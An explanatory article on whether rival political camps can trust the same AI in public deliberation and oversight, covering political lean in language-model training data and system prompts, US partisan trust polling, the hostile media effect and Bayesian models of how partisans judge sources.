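# Cross-partisan trust in AI for public deliberation and oversight

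## What does it mean for rival political camps to trust the same AI?

Cross-partisan trust is the willingness of opposed political camps to rely on the same source, system or process. A statistics office has it when government and opposition quote the same unemployment figure, and an election commission has it when the losing party accepts the count. Researchers and public bodies are now testing AI in roles that seem to need this trust, such as summarising public consultations or helping divided groups write a joint statement. Many people call trust a precondition for such projects, but they can mean several different things by that, and an AI that both camps trust may still get its facts wrong.

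### Language models and where their politics come from

Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI that writes and converses in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. A developer first trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts the next word well. The developer then tunes it on example conversations and on judgements about which of two answers is better. The operator, who runs the service, can then place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and the model gives these priority over what the user types. A political lean can enter at any of these stages.

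The political lean of training text is now fairly well documented. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three openly documented models and used other language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. Only about 5% of the documents in the initial training collections leaned either way. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In the two tuning datasets, both from a single model, the ratio was above four to one and above six to one. The sorting probably understated the gap, since it missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated with those in the data at 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Eight issues are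 not many, and the initial training collections had very similar politics, so these results can't show what a model trained on right-leaning text would do.

Instructions are much quicker to change than training data. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces the edits that xAI, the developer of Grok, made to one set of its instructions in a single week of July 2025. On 9 July xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that were well substantiated. On 12 July it put a similar line back. On 15 July it added a requirement that answers come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of xAI or its founder, Elon Musk. Outsiders can see these edits because xAI publishes the instructions, but most providers keep theirs confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. An operator could also deliberately bias a model,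 and *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a method for detecting this. For one trial, the researchers rewrote Grok 4's real instructions by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview, keeping the original structure and tone.

A new release can change how an AI model responds to political questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares the same conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question, while Grok 4.3 gave 34% of strongly liberal users a position straight away. The comparison does not show why the behaviour changed. For a political party deciding whether to rely on such a system, a check made in spring may no longer hold in autumn.

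### Deliberation and three public uses

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before a collective choice. According to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026), participants need relevant information and a roughly equal chance to speak and be heard, they should aim at the common good rather than strategic advantage, and they should be able to trace the outcome back to the discussion. These demands are hard to meet with large numbers of people. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma between equality, mass participation and real deliberation. A referendum counts everyone equally but requires no discussion. An open online forum has plenty of discussion, but organised interests can dominate it. A citizens' assembly can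 be both equal and thoughtful, but only for the few people in the room. Language models are attractive here because they can read thousands of contributions quickly.

AI mediation is the use of an AI to summarise, steer or reconcile what the members of a group say. In experiments, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements of common ground for small groups. Weinberg reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI analysis to work through more than 4,000 long written responses on a contested land-use question. The people who wrote the responses have to trust a summary they cannot easily check. Weinberg imagines a state consultation on healthcare with 15,000 responses, in which the AI summarises a real split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure".

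A second use is to summarise or check evidence. Members of an assembly on lowering the voting age might want to know what happened in countries that had already done it. Tessler and colleagues discuss an AI "expert on tap" that would answer such questions from a balanced briefing pack that people had vetted beforehand, or by searching the web. Many voters may already do something similar on their own. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that around 13% of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their choice.

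AI could also help with institutional oversight, in which legislatures, auditors, courts or regulators check public bodies or companies. Weinberg proposes that the organisers of a consultation, together with independent auditors, use AI to compare citizens' recommendations with later laws and decisions, and record what officials discarded. This is still a proposal. Unlike the other uses, it could produce findings that embarrass whoever is in power, which gives the governing party a motive to call the AI biased.

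### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property. Whether people trust a source is therefore a separate question from whether they should. Trust also usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. This means "do people trust AI?" has no single answer, since conservatives and progressives might both trust an AI to count survey responses while only one camp trusts it to describe them.

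Many philosophers think trust is more than reliance because trust can be betrayed. People rely on an alarm clock, but its failure doesn't betray them the way a friend's broken promise does. Software probably can't betray anyone, though the company that tunes and instructs it surely can. Defining cross-partisan trust as willingness to rely on an AI leaves open whether people can trust software in this stronger sense.

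The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, argues that trust is valuable to the people who place it only if they place it well. Some people trust too much, like the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and others too little, like the parents who refused a measles vaccine that was far safer than the disease. Opinion polls are little help in judging whether trust is well placed. In a 2007 British poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures describe attitudes to whole professions and are no evidence of whether a particular doctor or journalist is honest.

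O'Neill argues that people need evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation in a form they can judge. She notes that polls showed trust declining over two or three decades in which audit and reporting grew, and suspects this was partly because much of the information was useless to non-experts. If she is right, a developer could make an AI more accurate, publish a long technical audit to prove it, and gain no trust. It would be worse if a friendly manner or a reassuring label raised trust in a system that does not deserve it, which is also possible.

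### Seeming neutral and being accurate

Perceived neutrality is people's judgement that a source does not favour either side, though neutrality itself has several competing formal definitions. Accuracy is how often the source's factual statements match the truth or the best available evidence. People use perceived neutrality as a stand-in for accuracy because someone who cannot check a claim about hospital spending can still notice whether the answer sounds partisan.

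Democratic theory gives some reason to care about appearances. Rosanvallon (2010), in *Democracy as Impartiality*, considers what entitles unelected bodies such as regulators to their authority. He distinguishes independence, a status that rules can guarantee, from impartiality, a quality of conduct that means neither prejudging a question nor favoring one party to a dispute. A regulator can be free of government control and still be biased. In his view, a regulator must also make its impartiality evident to everyone, and he gives tests of its procedure much higher priority than tests of its results. That ordering is reasonable when a body weighs competing interests and no answer is simply correct, but it is less suitable for an AI that states facts.

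Of Rosanvallon's two emblems of impartial justice, the scales stand for balance between the parties and the blindfold for a more detached approach. An AI can imitate the scales by giving each camp equal space and courtesy, but if one camp is mistaken about the facts, the result looks fair but is misleading.

Suppose a town closes some residential streets to through traffic, and hospital records show that road injuries then fell by a fifth. The ruling party says injuries fell, but the opposition, which wants the streets reopened, says they rose. Both parties ask an AI whether injuries rose or fell.

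| | Both camps think the AI neutral | One camp thinks the AI biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The answer is accurate** | It reports a fall of a fifth. Both parties accept the figure and argue about whether the delays to drivers are worth it. | It reports a fall of a fifth. The opposition calls it the council's mouthpiece and ignores the figure. |
| **The answer is inaccurate** | It reports that injuries hardly changed, about midway between the parties' claims. Both find this fair. | It reports that injuries fell by half. The opposition objects, correctly, and stops using it. |

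The two accurate answers are identical, so nobody could tell from the text alone which reaction would follow. An opinion poll would show whether the camps think the AI is neutral, and the hospital records would show whether it is right, but neither check can replace the other. The most worrying case is probably an inaccurate answer that both sides like, because nobody complains and so nobody checks the records.

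### Four claims inside "precondition"

To call trust a precondition is to predict that something will fail without it. There are at least four candidates for what fails:

1. Participation: people will not take part.
2. Belief: people will not believe what the AI tells them.
3. Losers' consent: those who did not get what they wanted will not accept the decision as fair.
4. Survival: the arrangement will not outlast a change of government.

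The claim that people must trust an AI to take part or believe is false if distrustful people do these things anyway. Finding that trusting people take part more, or believe more, is therefore not enough to establish it. The weaker claim, that distrust makes participation or belief less likely, needs a measured difference between trusting and distrustful people.

Participation is the easiest to test. Organisers can invite people at random to an AI-led or a human-led discussion and count who turns up from each camp. Behaviour is better evidence here than survey answers because, as O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, people who tell pollsters that they distrust companies and professions still drink tap water and ask for operations. But when people cannot opt out, their behaviour shows neither trust nor mistrust. This limits her argument's use for oversight, since citizens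 cannot opt out of the national auditor as they can an online forum.

The natural test of belief is to record what people think before and after the AI's answer, and how far they trust it. Tessler and colleagues warn of algorithm aversion, in which people resist an algorithm's results even when those results are demonstrably better than a human's. They also report that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments saw its statements as more impartial than those of human mediators, so the aversion is not universal. Someone who distrusts the AI may still read the document it cites and be convinced by that.

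Losers' consent raises an old problem about legitimacy, a word that has the same double meaning as trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it is, from a normative one, in which its power must actually be justified. Rousseau thought the outvoted should accept the result because a properly conducted vote reveals the common good, and so shows them they were mistaken about it. Pure proceduralists think they should accept it because people will always disagree about outcomes and a fair process is all anyone can ask for. The philosopher David Estlund objects that a coin toss is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain what is special about democracy. These theories imply different standards for an AI. If a decision binds because it is likely to be correct, errors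 in the evidence undermine it, while a proceduralist would worry more about whether the AI gave everyone an equal hearing.

An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that politics consists of organised factions competing for power, and that losers keep taking part because they have a reasonable prospect of winning later. If so, a party might accept a decision from an AI-assisted process it distrusts, provided that the next election is open. A party that expected never to win would be little reassured by a mediator, even one it considered perfectly fair. To test the consent claim, researchers have to question the losing side after the decision and compare it with the losers in a similar process without AI, because an average over all participants would include the winners' satisfaction.

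Survival is the hardest to study, since it takes years and a transfer of power. It deserves attention because, as Rosanvallon argues, an independent authority depends on its reputation, which it can lose faster than it gained it, whereas a government that has lost public confidence can legally stay until the end of its term. France abolished its broadcasting regulator, the Commission Nationale de la Communication et des Libertés, in 1989, after a series of controversies and a scandal had destroyed its credibility in only three years. This is only one case, and it involves a regulator with legal powers. A new government might well keep an AI tool it distrusts because the tool is cheap, or scrap a trusted one because its predecessors bought it. The developer may also retire the model before any election takes place. Researchers queried Grok 3 in February 2026, but it was no longer available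 when they published their audit that September.

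## How far do partisans trust institutions and AI today?

A change of government can end an AI oversight project, and in the United States it also reverses which party trusts the federal government. In September 2024, under Democrat Joe Biden, about 9% of Republicans trusted the executive branch a great deal or a fair amount. A year later, under Republican Donald Trump, 92% did, compared with 4% of Democrats, according to Gallup's *U.S. Trust in Government Depends Upon Party Control* (2025).

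The partisan gap in trust in American government has widened since the 1970s. In that decade, 49% of people who identified with the party opposed to the president trusted the executive branch, and this decade the average is 7%. On domestic problems, the trust of the president's own side has hardly changed in fifty years (70% then, 71% now), while opponents' trust fell from 54% to 18%. Most of the long decline in trust therefore comes from the losing side, whose consent a public decision most needs, and from independents, whose average trust is down 26 points. The decline is continuing, and Jones (2026), in *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths*, reports record lows for all three branches in Gallup's latest poll.

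### Which gaps flip and which persist

Only some party gaps in trust reverse when the presidency changes parties. The table below compares poll results under Biden and under Trump, but the polls asked different questions. Gallup's figures combine "a great deal" and "a fair amount" of trust; its 2022 and 2024 party figures come from The Hill and the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,036 adults how far they trust different sources for information about the government for its *State of the Facts 2026* (2026). Its figures in the table include "a moderate amount" of trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) covers 5,193 adults and combines "a lot of" and "some" trust. The last row comes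 from a separate Pew series on confidence in journalists.

| | Under Biden | Under Trump | More trusting party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive branch (Gallup) | Republicans 7%, Democrats 86% (2022) | Republicans 92%, Democrats 4% (2025) | Flips |
| Information from federal agencies (AP-NORC) | Republicans 26%, Democrats 72% (2024) | Republicans 49%, Democrats 41% (2026) | Flips |
| Judicial branch (Gallup) | Republicans 71%, Democrats 23% (2024) | Republicans 81%, Democrats 24% (2025) | Republicans both times |
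| Information from national news organisations (Pew) | Republicans 40%, Democrats 78% (2024) | Republicans 50%, Democrats 73% (2026) | Democrats both times |
| Journalists (Pew) | Republicans 23%, Democrats 66% (2024) | Republicans 25%, Democrats 61% (2025) | Democrats both times |

Trust in the courts probably follows party control too, although the courts look like an exception. Gallup said in 2022 that people trust a branch more when their own party controls it, and it included the Supreme Court, where Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine justices. The 2024 election left that majority in place, and Republicans went on trusting the courts more. Rulings also matter. Gallup links much of the recent fall in trust among supporters of the sitting president to the Biden years, when the court issued several conservative decisions and ended the constitutional right to abortion.

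Democrats have trusted national news more than Republicans have in all eleven Pew surveys since February 2016. Although no party controls the news media, Republican trust also seems to depend on who is president. Republican trust fell from 49% in November 2019 to 35% in June 2021, after Biden took office. It rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, then fell to 44% by that autumn. In *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, Fischer (2026) reports that 22% of Republicans trusted the mass media in Gallup's September 2026 figures, up from 8% a year earlier, compared with 50% of Democrats.

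Pew and Gallup polled in the same month, yet Pew's figure for Republicans' trust in the news media is more than twice Gallup's. Question wording probably explains most of the gap. Gallup asks whether the media report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", while Pew asks about information from news organisations and accepts "some" trust as an answer. Comparisons of trust in AI and trust in the news mean little unless both are measured with the same question.

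A flip in trust is limited evidence that people care more about who controls an institution than about how it behaves, which is roughly what Gallup concluded in 2025. A new president also changes what the executive branch does, so a Democrat who trusted it in 2024 and distrusted it in 2025 might simply dislike the new policies.

The president's party can't fully explain how much partisans trust information from federal agencies. In September 2020, during Trump's first term, AP-NORC found that 56% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans had at least moderate trust in it, but in his second term Democrats were the less trusting side. But the share of Republicans who think the president's political beliefs strongly influence federal information rose from 45% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while Republican trust in the agencies nearly doubled. Apparently many Republicans did not need to see the agencies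 as neutral in order to trust them. AP-NORC surveyed only a few hundred people from each party, so the ten-point rise is suggestive at best.

Party gaps are also large outside government. In June 2026 Gallup asked 1,001 adults "how much confidence you, yourself, have" in a list of institutions. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) reports that Republicans were on average 13 points more confident than Democrats across the core institutions, a record. The gap was 70 points for the presidency, 46 for the military and 40 for the Supreme Court. Democrats had more confidence in universities, public schools, trade unions and the press.

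Some partisan gaps are small, but this can reflect low trust in both parties. Democrats and Republicans differ less over Congress, but confidence in it is at or near its lowest since 1993. *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (Axios, 2026) reports average confidence of 27% across all 14 core institutions. The parties also have similar trust in the public, but at a level that makes it a weak basis for a citizens' assembly. *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters* (Scribner, 2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans trust the American people to make democratic decisions. The overall figure, 51%, is the lowest since Gallup began asking in 1974.

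State and local governments are more promising. In 2025, 68% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans trusted their state government, and 79% and 61% trusted their local government. Gallup warns that the state averages hide differences between states, since Democrats in Texas and Republicans in California probably trust their state governments much less than the averages imply. Even so, a town council is likely in a better position than a federal department to try an AI summariser.

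Scientists still have more credibility than most sources, but they have lost some since 2020. AP-NORC found that 49% of adults would be extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, down from 63%. These figures cover all adults, so they don't show whether one party accounts for the drop.

### Liking AI, using it and believing it

Polls about AI tend to combine several different attitudes. A person can dislike AI but still use it daily, or enjoy using it but doubt what it tells them about an election.

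Republicans view AI more favourably than Democrats do. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports a progressive polling project's survey of 1–5 October 2026, in which 54% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 39% unfavourably. The public as a whole split 46% to 45%. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters in April found that 61% of Democrats viewed AI unfavourably. Democrats are also more likely to say AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so.

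Favourability is not very stable. Navigator polls found 55% of Republicans favourable in December 2025, 47% in September 2026 and 54% in October. Some of this variation is presumably sampling noise, but the October poll also came a few weeks after Trump held a summit with technology companies. It would be unwise to plan a multi-year public programme around one month's rating.

Americans are using AI more, but their opinion of it has worsened. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. AP-NORC found that the share who expect AI to do society more harm than good rose from 44% to 52% over roughly the following year. Navigator found that 56% of Americans use AI at least weekly, and that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of it also use it. The number of people who use a government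 chatbot would therefore be a poor measure of how much they trust it.

More Americans use AI than trust it. In a February 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI but only 35% trusted it a fair amount or a great deal, with Republicans more trusting than Democrats or independents. Trust in AI as a source of government information is lower still. AP-NORC asked about fifteen such sources, and AI chatbots came last. Only 7% of adults trusted them a great deal or quite a bit, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all. Trust was also low for federal agencies (11%) and the president (15%).

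People seem to expect AI to be more helpful for explaining information than for verifying it. In the same survey, 46% thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, but only 22% thought it would make it easier to know what information about the government is true. Only 9% would be extremely or very likely to consider something factual because an AI had verified it. One reason may be that people can't easily check the AI itself. Only 20% told AP-NORC that it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate. People might therefore resist AI summaries of a long budget less than AI rulings on which party has described the budget correctly. This is a guess from national averages, and partisans' reactions to particular fact-checking bots are better evidence about such rulings.

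### Trusting AI in politics

Labow reports that only 21% of Americans had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue in the 2026 midterm elections, 12% to find out how to vote and 10% to decide whom to vote for. These are still millions of people. The day before the election, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that some chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

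The poll numbers may understate how much people rely on AI. When AP-NORC asked where people go first to check news about the midterms, 37% named an internet search and 4% a chatbot. But search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, so many of those searchers will have read an AI's answer without thinking of it as one. When AP-NORC asked specifically about "AI-powered search results", 15% said they would trust them a great deal or quite a bit to report the midterm results accurately, compared with 34% for official government certifications.

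The partisan flip appears in AI polling when the question mentions the government. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for a wider study, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% in 2024 to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Majorities of both parties are doubtful, but Democrats are now more so. A federal AI mediator or auditor might well follow the same pattern and lose one party's confidence at each change of president.

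Neither party has much credibility on AI. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. Navigator found that 44% trusted neither or were unsure, about twice the share for immigration. Fox News, by contrast, reported 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans, which leaves almost no one undecided. A pollster who presses people to choose a party will find two nearly equal groups and miss the large group that trusts neither.

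### Does distrust of institutions push people towards AI?

People who have lost faith in politicians might prefer a machine. The best-known figures supporting this idea come from the Collective Intelligence Project, which consults the public about AI. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the project's online dialogues with 1,052 people in 68 countries. Of the participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

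The same people answered both questions, so the 30-point difference can't come from comparing two different groups. It shows that many people who take part in such dialogues trust a chatbot more than they trust politicians. The sample is too small to give a figure for any one country, since 1,052 people across 68 countries is about fifteen per country. The comparison is also uneven, because people choose their chatbot and can stop using it at any time, whereas "elected officials" includes everyone they voted against. Acting in someone's interests also differs from getting facts right. People could trust a helpful, patient chatbot to act in their interests, as 58% did, and still rank it at the bottom of AP-NORC's list of sources on government. The published results do not compare supporters of rival parties, so they don't measure cross-partisan trust.

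Evidence from outside the United States also fits the pattern of election winners trusting government more than losers do. Tech and Social Cohesion cites a survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, in which 69% of people who felt they had a say in what government does reported high or moderately high trust, against 22% of those who felt they had none. Causation could run either way, since people who trust a government may more readily believe that it listens. Elections may shift trust less sharply in countries where several parties share power than in America, where one party wins the whole executive. Supporters of a small coalition partner, for example, still have ministers of their own even when another party's leader is prime minister.

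Democrats lost trust in the federal government between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans gained it. This shift allows a rough test of whether distrust of government drives people to AI. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly rose from 59% to 65%, while the Republican share fell from 60% to 53%. For AI companies, this is the opposite of what we would expect if people turned to AI as a substitute for government. In 2026, Democrats trusted the federal government less than Republicans did and also had a lower opinion of AI.

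This counts against the substitution idea, though not decisively. Trump argued at the September summit that AI companies should regulate themselves, so Democrats may be reacting to an alliance between the president and the industry. The link could disappear under a different president. Confidence in a company also differs from willingness to use its product. In the Collective Intelligence Project's dialogues, participants trusted AI companies much less than they trusted their chatbots. The polls so far tend to suggest that distrust spreads from institutions to AI, but they compare whole parties, and a party average can hide members who no longer trust officials and would willingly let a chatbot decide. To find these people, a study would need to measure each person's trust in institutions and then offer them a real choice between an AI-run process and a human-run one. An experiment in Germany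 on AI-run deliberation comes closer to this than any of the American polls.

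## Why might one camp distrust an accurate source?

A party that trusts the news or a federal agency far less than the other party does may have noticed a real bias. But a gap in trust can also develop when the source is accurate and favours nobody. People committed to a side may perceive a report differently from everyone else. Even people who reason carefully can come to distrust a good source if they judge it by beliefs that are slightly wrong.

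### The hostile media effect

The hostile media effect is the tendency of committed people on both sides to see the same even-handed report as biased against them. This seems odd at first, because people usually find support for their own views in mixed evidence. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies of whether it deters crime, and the groups moved further apart even though the studies gave mixed results. With news coverage, partisans seem to do the opposite and see hostility in reports that others find balanced.

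*The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, published by Vallone, Ross and Lepper in 1985, gave the first solid demonstration. They showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total, about the 1982 massacre of civilians by Christian militiamen in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon. Much of the coverage concerned how far Israel was responsible. Of the students, 68 were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral feelings. They watched the segments, mostly in mixed groups, and then answered questions about them.

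| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable / unfavourable | 16% / 57% | 19% / 54% | 42% / 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

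Vallone and colleagues think both camps saw bias for two reasons. First, partisans compare a report with what they believe to be true, so camps with opposing beliefs will both object to a report that falls between their views. Second, the camps seem to perceive or remember the same report differently, since they gave very different counts of its favourable and unfavourable references. The camps still disagreed about bias after the researchers adjusted statistically for these differences in perceived content, so both mechanisms probably contribute.

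Partisans who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their side. This is discouraging if we hope that better-informed citizens would agree on which sources are fair. One reasonable explanation is that people who know more can think of more facts that a report left out. But the students who claimed the most knowledage also tended to be the most emotionally involved (the correlation was 0.74), so the study can't clearly separate the effect of knowledge from that of emotional involvement.

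The experiment did not measure whether the coverage was fair. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students on every question, which might suggest that the news leaned against Israel. But this held only for neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict. The more knowledgeable ones gave ratings of bias about midway between those of the two camps. The camps contradicted each other about the direction of the bias, so at least one was wrong, but the study can't show which.

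The effect does not always appear. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the same researchers telephoned 160 registered voters, and 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it hurt their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of those participants felt strongly about either candidate. Scores of later experiments and surveys have found the effect in other disputes, but it should not be expected from everyone who votes for a party. Activists and politicians are more likely to show it, and they are also best placed to denounce an AI mediator in public. Vallone and colleagues expected even the most impartial mediators, such as referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators, to face accusations of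 bias.

Whom people talk to and what they read may also affect their trust in a source. Eveland and Shah (2003) suggest that talking politics with like-minded people could reinforce Republicans' belief that the media lean left. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* summarises an experiment in which the readers who most distrusted the media tended to be the most biased when rating news content. If that holds for AI, developers who ask the public to rate a model for bias will get the least reliable ratings from the people whose trust they most want to win.

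### Judging a source by what one already believes

Economists have shown that partisans could distrust a good source without misperceiving anything it says. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) begin with the fact that people unsure of a source's quality rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expected. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The new odds that a source is good equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely its report would be from a good source than from a bad one.

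Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a new tax will cost jobs and sees a report about it in an unfamiliar newspaper. A good newspaper would get the answer right, and a bad one would guess at random. If the paper reports that the tax will cost jobs, the reader thinks a good paper had an 80% chance of reporting this and a bad one 50%, so the reader's odds that the paper is good rise by a factor of 1.6. If it reports no job losses, the odds fall to 0.4 times what they were. Both updates are rational, but they let news firms gain a reputation for quality by slanting their reports towards their customers' beliefs. In this model, the resulting bias can leave everyone worse off, including the firms.

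Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, ask what happens over many issues. In their model, people form their own rough view of each issue, from logic or personal experience, and use it as a yardstick for the sources they read. They believe that this yardstick has no political bias, though it may have a little. The more often a source agrees with their own view, the more accurate they think it is. In the simplest version, a person's trust in a source settles at

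trust = α + bβ/a

where α is the source's accuracy (the correlation between its reports and the truth) and β is its political lean, from −1 for entirely left to 1 for entirely right. The letters a and b stand for the accuracy and lean of the person's own reasoning.

Most people can't work out much about climate change or election fraud by themselves, so a is small, and dividing by it turns a slight bias into a large one. For a mildly conservative person with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 gets a trust of 0.6, which is correct. A right-leaning source with an accuracy of only 0.3 and a lean of 0.7 gets 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 / 0.2 = 0.65, so this person prefers a source that is half as accurate. A left-leaning source with the same accuracy and an equally strong lean would get −0.05, and the person would regard it as worthless.

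In this version people trust the neutral source as much as it deserves, but they trust a worse one more. When people also know which position each party takes, both camps see an accurate, neutral source as leaning towards the other side. With the numbers above, the conservative reader would put the neutral source's lean at about −0.35. This closely resembles the hostile media effect, although nobody in the model misreads or misremembers a report. People who are unsure how good their own judgement is may also become overconfident in it and then give accurate sources too little credit.

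In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, competition between independently owned outlets can reduce bias. In the later model by Gentzkow and colleagues, competition can increase bias, and reading a wide range of sources may leave people just as divided. One likely reason for the difference is that people in the later model never learn the truth about any issue, whereas independent evidence of the truth reduces bias in the earlier one. If so, offering citizens a choice of many AI models will do little for cross-partisan trust unless they can sometimes find out which AI model was right.

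### Fifty disputed claims

In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, the truth favours neither side on average. When it does favour one side, an unbiased source can lose a camp's trust even if both camps thought well of it at first.

Suppose a source rules on 50 disputed claims, and either camp A or camp B is right on each. The truth favours A on 60% of the claims, and the source is right 90% of the time. It rules for A correctly when A is right, or mistakenly when B is right. That comes to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the claims, or 29 out of 50.

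Neither camp can check individual claims, so each judges the source by its overall tally. Members of A believe the truth favours them on 60% of the claims. Members of B believe it favours A on only 40%, so they expect an honest source to rule for A 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42% of the time. Both camps start with odds of 9 to 1 that the source is honest. The only alternative they consider is a partisan source that rules for A 65% of the time whatever the facts.

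Under Bayes' rule, A multiplies its odds by (0.58/0.65)²⁹ × (0.42/0.35)²¹, or about 1.69. B multiplies its odds by (0.42/0.65)²⁹ × (0.58/0.35)²¹, or about 0.13.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate at which it expects an honest source to rule for A | 58% | 42% |
| Odds that the source is honest, at the start | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| After 50 claims, 29 of them for A | 15 to 1 | 1.15 to 1 |
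| After 100 claims, 58 of them for A | 26 to 1 | 1 to 7 |

Camp B's confidence in the source has fallen from 90% to 53%. Its members reasoned correctly from the tally, and their only error was believing that they are usually right. Further rulings lower their confidence even more, because they see each new batch as more evidence of partisanship. Any fact-checker that rules against one party more often than the other faces this problem.

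A source that ruled 25 times for each camp would be much better at earning the trust of both, and each would put the odds that it is honest at about 50 to 1. But a source could get this result by assigning 25 wins to each camp at random, and it would then be right only about half the time. If the camps judged by the tally alone, this worthless source would be better at earning the trust of both than one that is right nine times out of ten.

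Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that B never doubts its own figure of 40%. If its members allowed a one-in-five chance that A's figure of 60% was correct, their odds that the source is honest would fall only to about 4 to 1. The second is that B suspects a subtle bias. The observed rate of 58% is closer to the 65% expected from a partisan source than to the 42% that B expects from an honest one. If B had feared only a blatant partisan that ruled for A 80% of the time, the same 29 rulings would have raised its odds that the source is honest to about 350 to 1. So a developer whose model has no large bias may still have trouble reassuring people who suspect a small one.

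The best remedy is probably to test the source on claims that both camps can later verify. Suppose the source rules on ten more claims, and both camps then learn that A was right on six and B on four. If the source got nine right and its one mistake went against B, B's odds would still rise from 1.15 to 1 to about 21 to 1, because a partisan source that ignored the facts would have done far worse on the claims B got right. But the claims have to be ones on which a partisan would be tempted to cheat, so a perfect record on football scores would give B no evidence of whether the source is partisan. The camps must also agree on what settles a claim, which is easier for the number of road injuries than for whether a traffic scheme was a success.

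People can be more suspicious than Bayes' rule justifies. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, ran a laboratory game about a hidden pot that is either blue or red. In each round, an adviser draws balls that give clues to the colour, then recommends a guess to another player. Some advisers earn money when the guess is right, others whenever it is blue, and others whenever it is red. The guesser doesn't know which kind of adviser they have. Guessers who see no balls of their own should always follow the advice, since even a doubtful clue is better than none, but they followed it only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow an adviser who had changed the recommendation or who had repeated the same colour for many rounds.

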